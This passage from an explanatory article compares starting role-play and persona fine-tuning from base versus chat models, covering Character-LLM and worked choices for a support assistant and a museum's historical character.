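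Felladrin also gave both models ordinary instruction data so that they would keep abilities other than role-play. For the model that started from a base model, 9,000 of the 16,093 conversations in the last stage were general instructions, creative writing and factual questions. Xu and colleagues also recommended instruction data when starting from a base model.

In Felladrin's tests with a plain transcript, the original chat model wrote the human's next line in five of six scenarios, and the role-play version did so in one. With the chat template, neither model made this mistake, and Felladrin reports no measured gain from role-play training in that format. A developer who needs only the chat format may find that a chat model already does some of what role-play training is supposed to teach.

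### Character-LLM

*Character-LLM* (2023), by Shao, Li and colleagues, was an early project of this kind. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model LLaMA 7B for each of nine historical and fictional characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort.

They began with a biography, usually the character's Wikipedia page. From it, they had GPT-3.5 list scenes that had probably occurred in the character's life, then write each scene as a script with dialogue and the character's private thoughts. Each character had between 1,400 and 2,200 scenes, with about 13 turns per scene. The number of scenes is above Unsloth's threshold for starting from a base model, though the project came before that advice.

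The researchers interviewed the characters and had GPT-3.5 rate the answers on five qualities. The trained characters did better than Alpaca and Vicuna on personality, memory, stability, and avoiding knowledge the character should not have, but struggled to express the characters' values. Other developers trained Alpaca and Vicuna as chat models from the same LLaMA model, so the comparison holds the base model constant, but Shao and colleagues only prompted these two to play the characters. The result shows the value of training a character, but it does not show whether it is better to start that training from LLaMA or from Vicuna.

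Starting from a base model did not stop the characters from knowing too much. At first, the model trained as Beethoven would answer a question about sorting a list in Python. The researchers added fewer than 100 "protective" scenes per character, in which someone keeps asking about things the character could not know and the character responds with confusion. Beethoven then replied that he did not understand the question, even though the test questions were new.

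LLaMA had learned about programming in pretraining, so this problem would arise whether fine-tuning started from a base model or a chat model. The corrected Beethoven's answer also begins with an apology and ends with a polite request for more detail, a little like a customer service reply. GPT-3.5 wrote the training scenes, so some of its polite style may have carried over.

### A worked choice: the support assistant

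Suppose a company has 400 dialogues for a cheerful customer support assistant. The table lists the steps for choosing a checkpoint and the basis for each.

| Step | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the dataset-size rule | Either start | Custom: Unsloth |
| Consider the purpose | Chat | Custom: Thinking Machines |
| Consider assistant style | Chat | The persona is itself an AI assistant |
| Consider conversational skill | Chat | Experiment: Xu and colleagues, with different model families |
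| Protect the refusals | Mix in safety examples and test again | Experiment: *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* |

The first step depends on what counts as a row. If each of the 400 dialogues contains five replies and the company trains on each reply separately, it has 2,000 rows, and the rule favours a base model even though the data are the same. The other steps more clearly favour a chat model. The company wants a polite, orderly manner, and 400 dialogues are unlikely to teach a base model both to be cheerful and to handle every kind of customer.

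The company should therefore start from a chat model. It should first try prompting the model to be cheerful, which may be enough and costs almost nothing. If it does fine-tune, the chemistry experiment suggests roughly one safety example for every 20 training examples. With 400 dialogues, that would be only 20 safety examples, which could hardly cover the range of harmful requests. The company would do better to include more and measure refusals before and after training.

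### A worked choice: the historical character

Now suppose a museum has 20,000 dialogues for an eighteenth-century ship's surgeon who must never sound like an AI.

| Step | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the dataset-size rule | Base | Custom: Unsloth |
| Avoid assistant style | Base | Experiment: Naous and colleagues, on simulated users |
| Check who wrote the dialogues | Rewrite assistant-like replies in character | Experiment: Doan and colleagues, on formatting |
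| Limit modern knowledge | Add scenes in which the surgeon is confused | Experiment, mostly through examples: Shao and colleagues |
| Choose the turn marker | Use the surgeon's name instead of "assistant" | Experiment: Šekrst; informal observation: Teknium and colleagues |
| Handle harmful requests | Add refusals in character and test them | Judgement, based on the warning from Naous and colleagues |

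A base model is the better first choice here, but the experimental support is indirect. Naous and colleagues found that starting from a base model gave a clear advantage in style, while Zhou and colleagues found similar prediction scores whether they started from a base model or a chat model. Both groups had far more data than the museum has. If more training gradually removes the difference, the advantage of a base model could be larger with the museum's smaller dataset. No one has tested this for a single character.

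The source of the dialogues may matter more than the checkpoint, especially if a chat model wrote all 20,000. Before training, the museum should read a sample and look for tidy lists and offers of further help as well as stock phrases.

With this much data, training from both the base model and the chat model, as Unsloth suggests, is also worthwhile. The museum should use the full dataset for both runs, because a smaller trial on 2,000 dialogues could exaggerate a difference that further training would remove. If the surgeon trained from the base model sounds right but can't hold a conversation, the museum could also add its weight changes to the chat model, though this could bring back some of the assistant.

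Neither starting point can guarantee that the surgeon will never sound like an AI. If the museum tests 2,000 replies and finds no stock phrases, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate at anywhere up to about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. If visitors receive 100,000 replies a month, up to 150 of them could contain a stock phrase. The museum could block most of these with a word filter with either starting point, but the filter would not detect a surgeon who speaks like a customer support agent.
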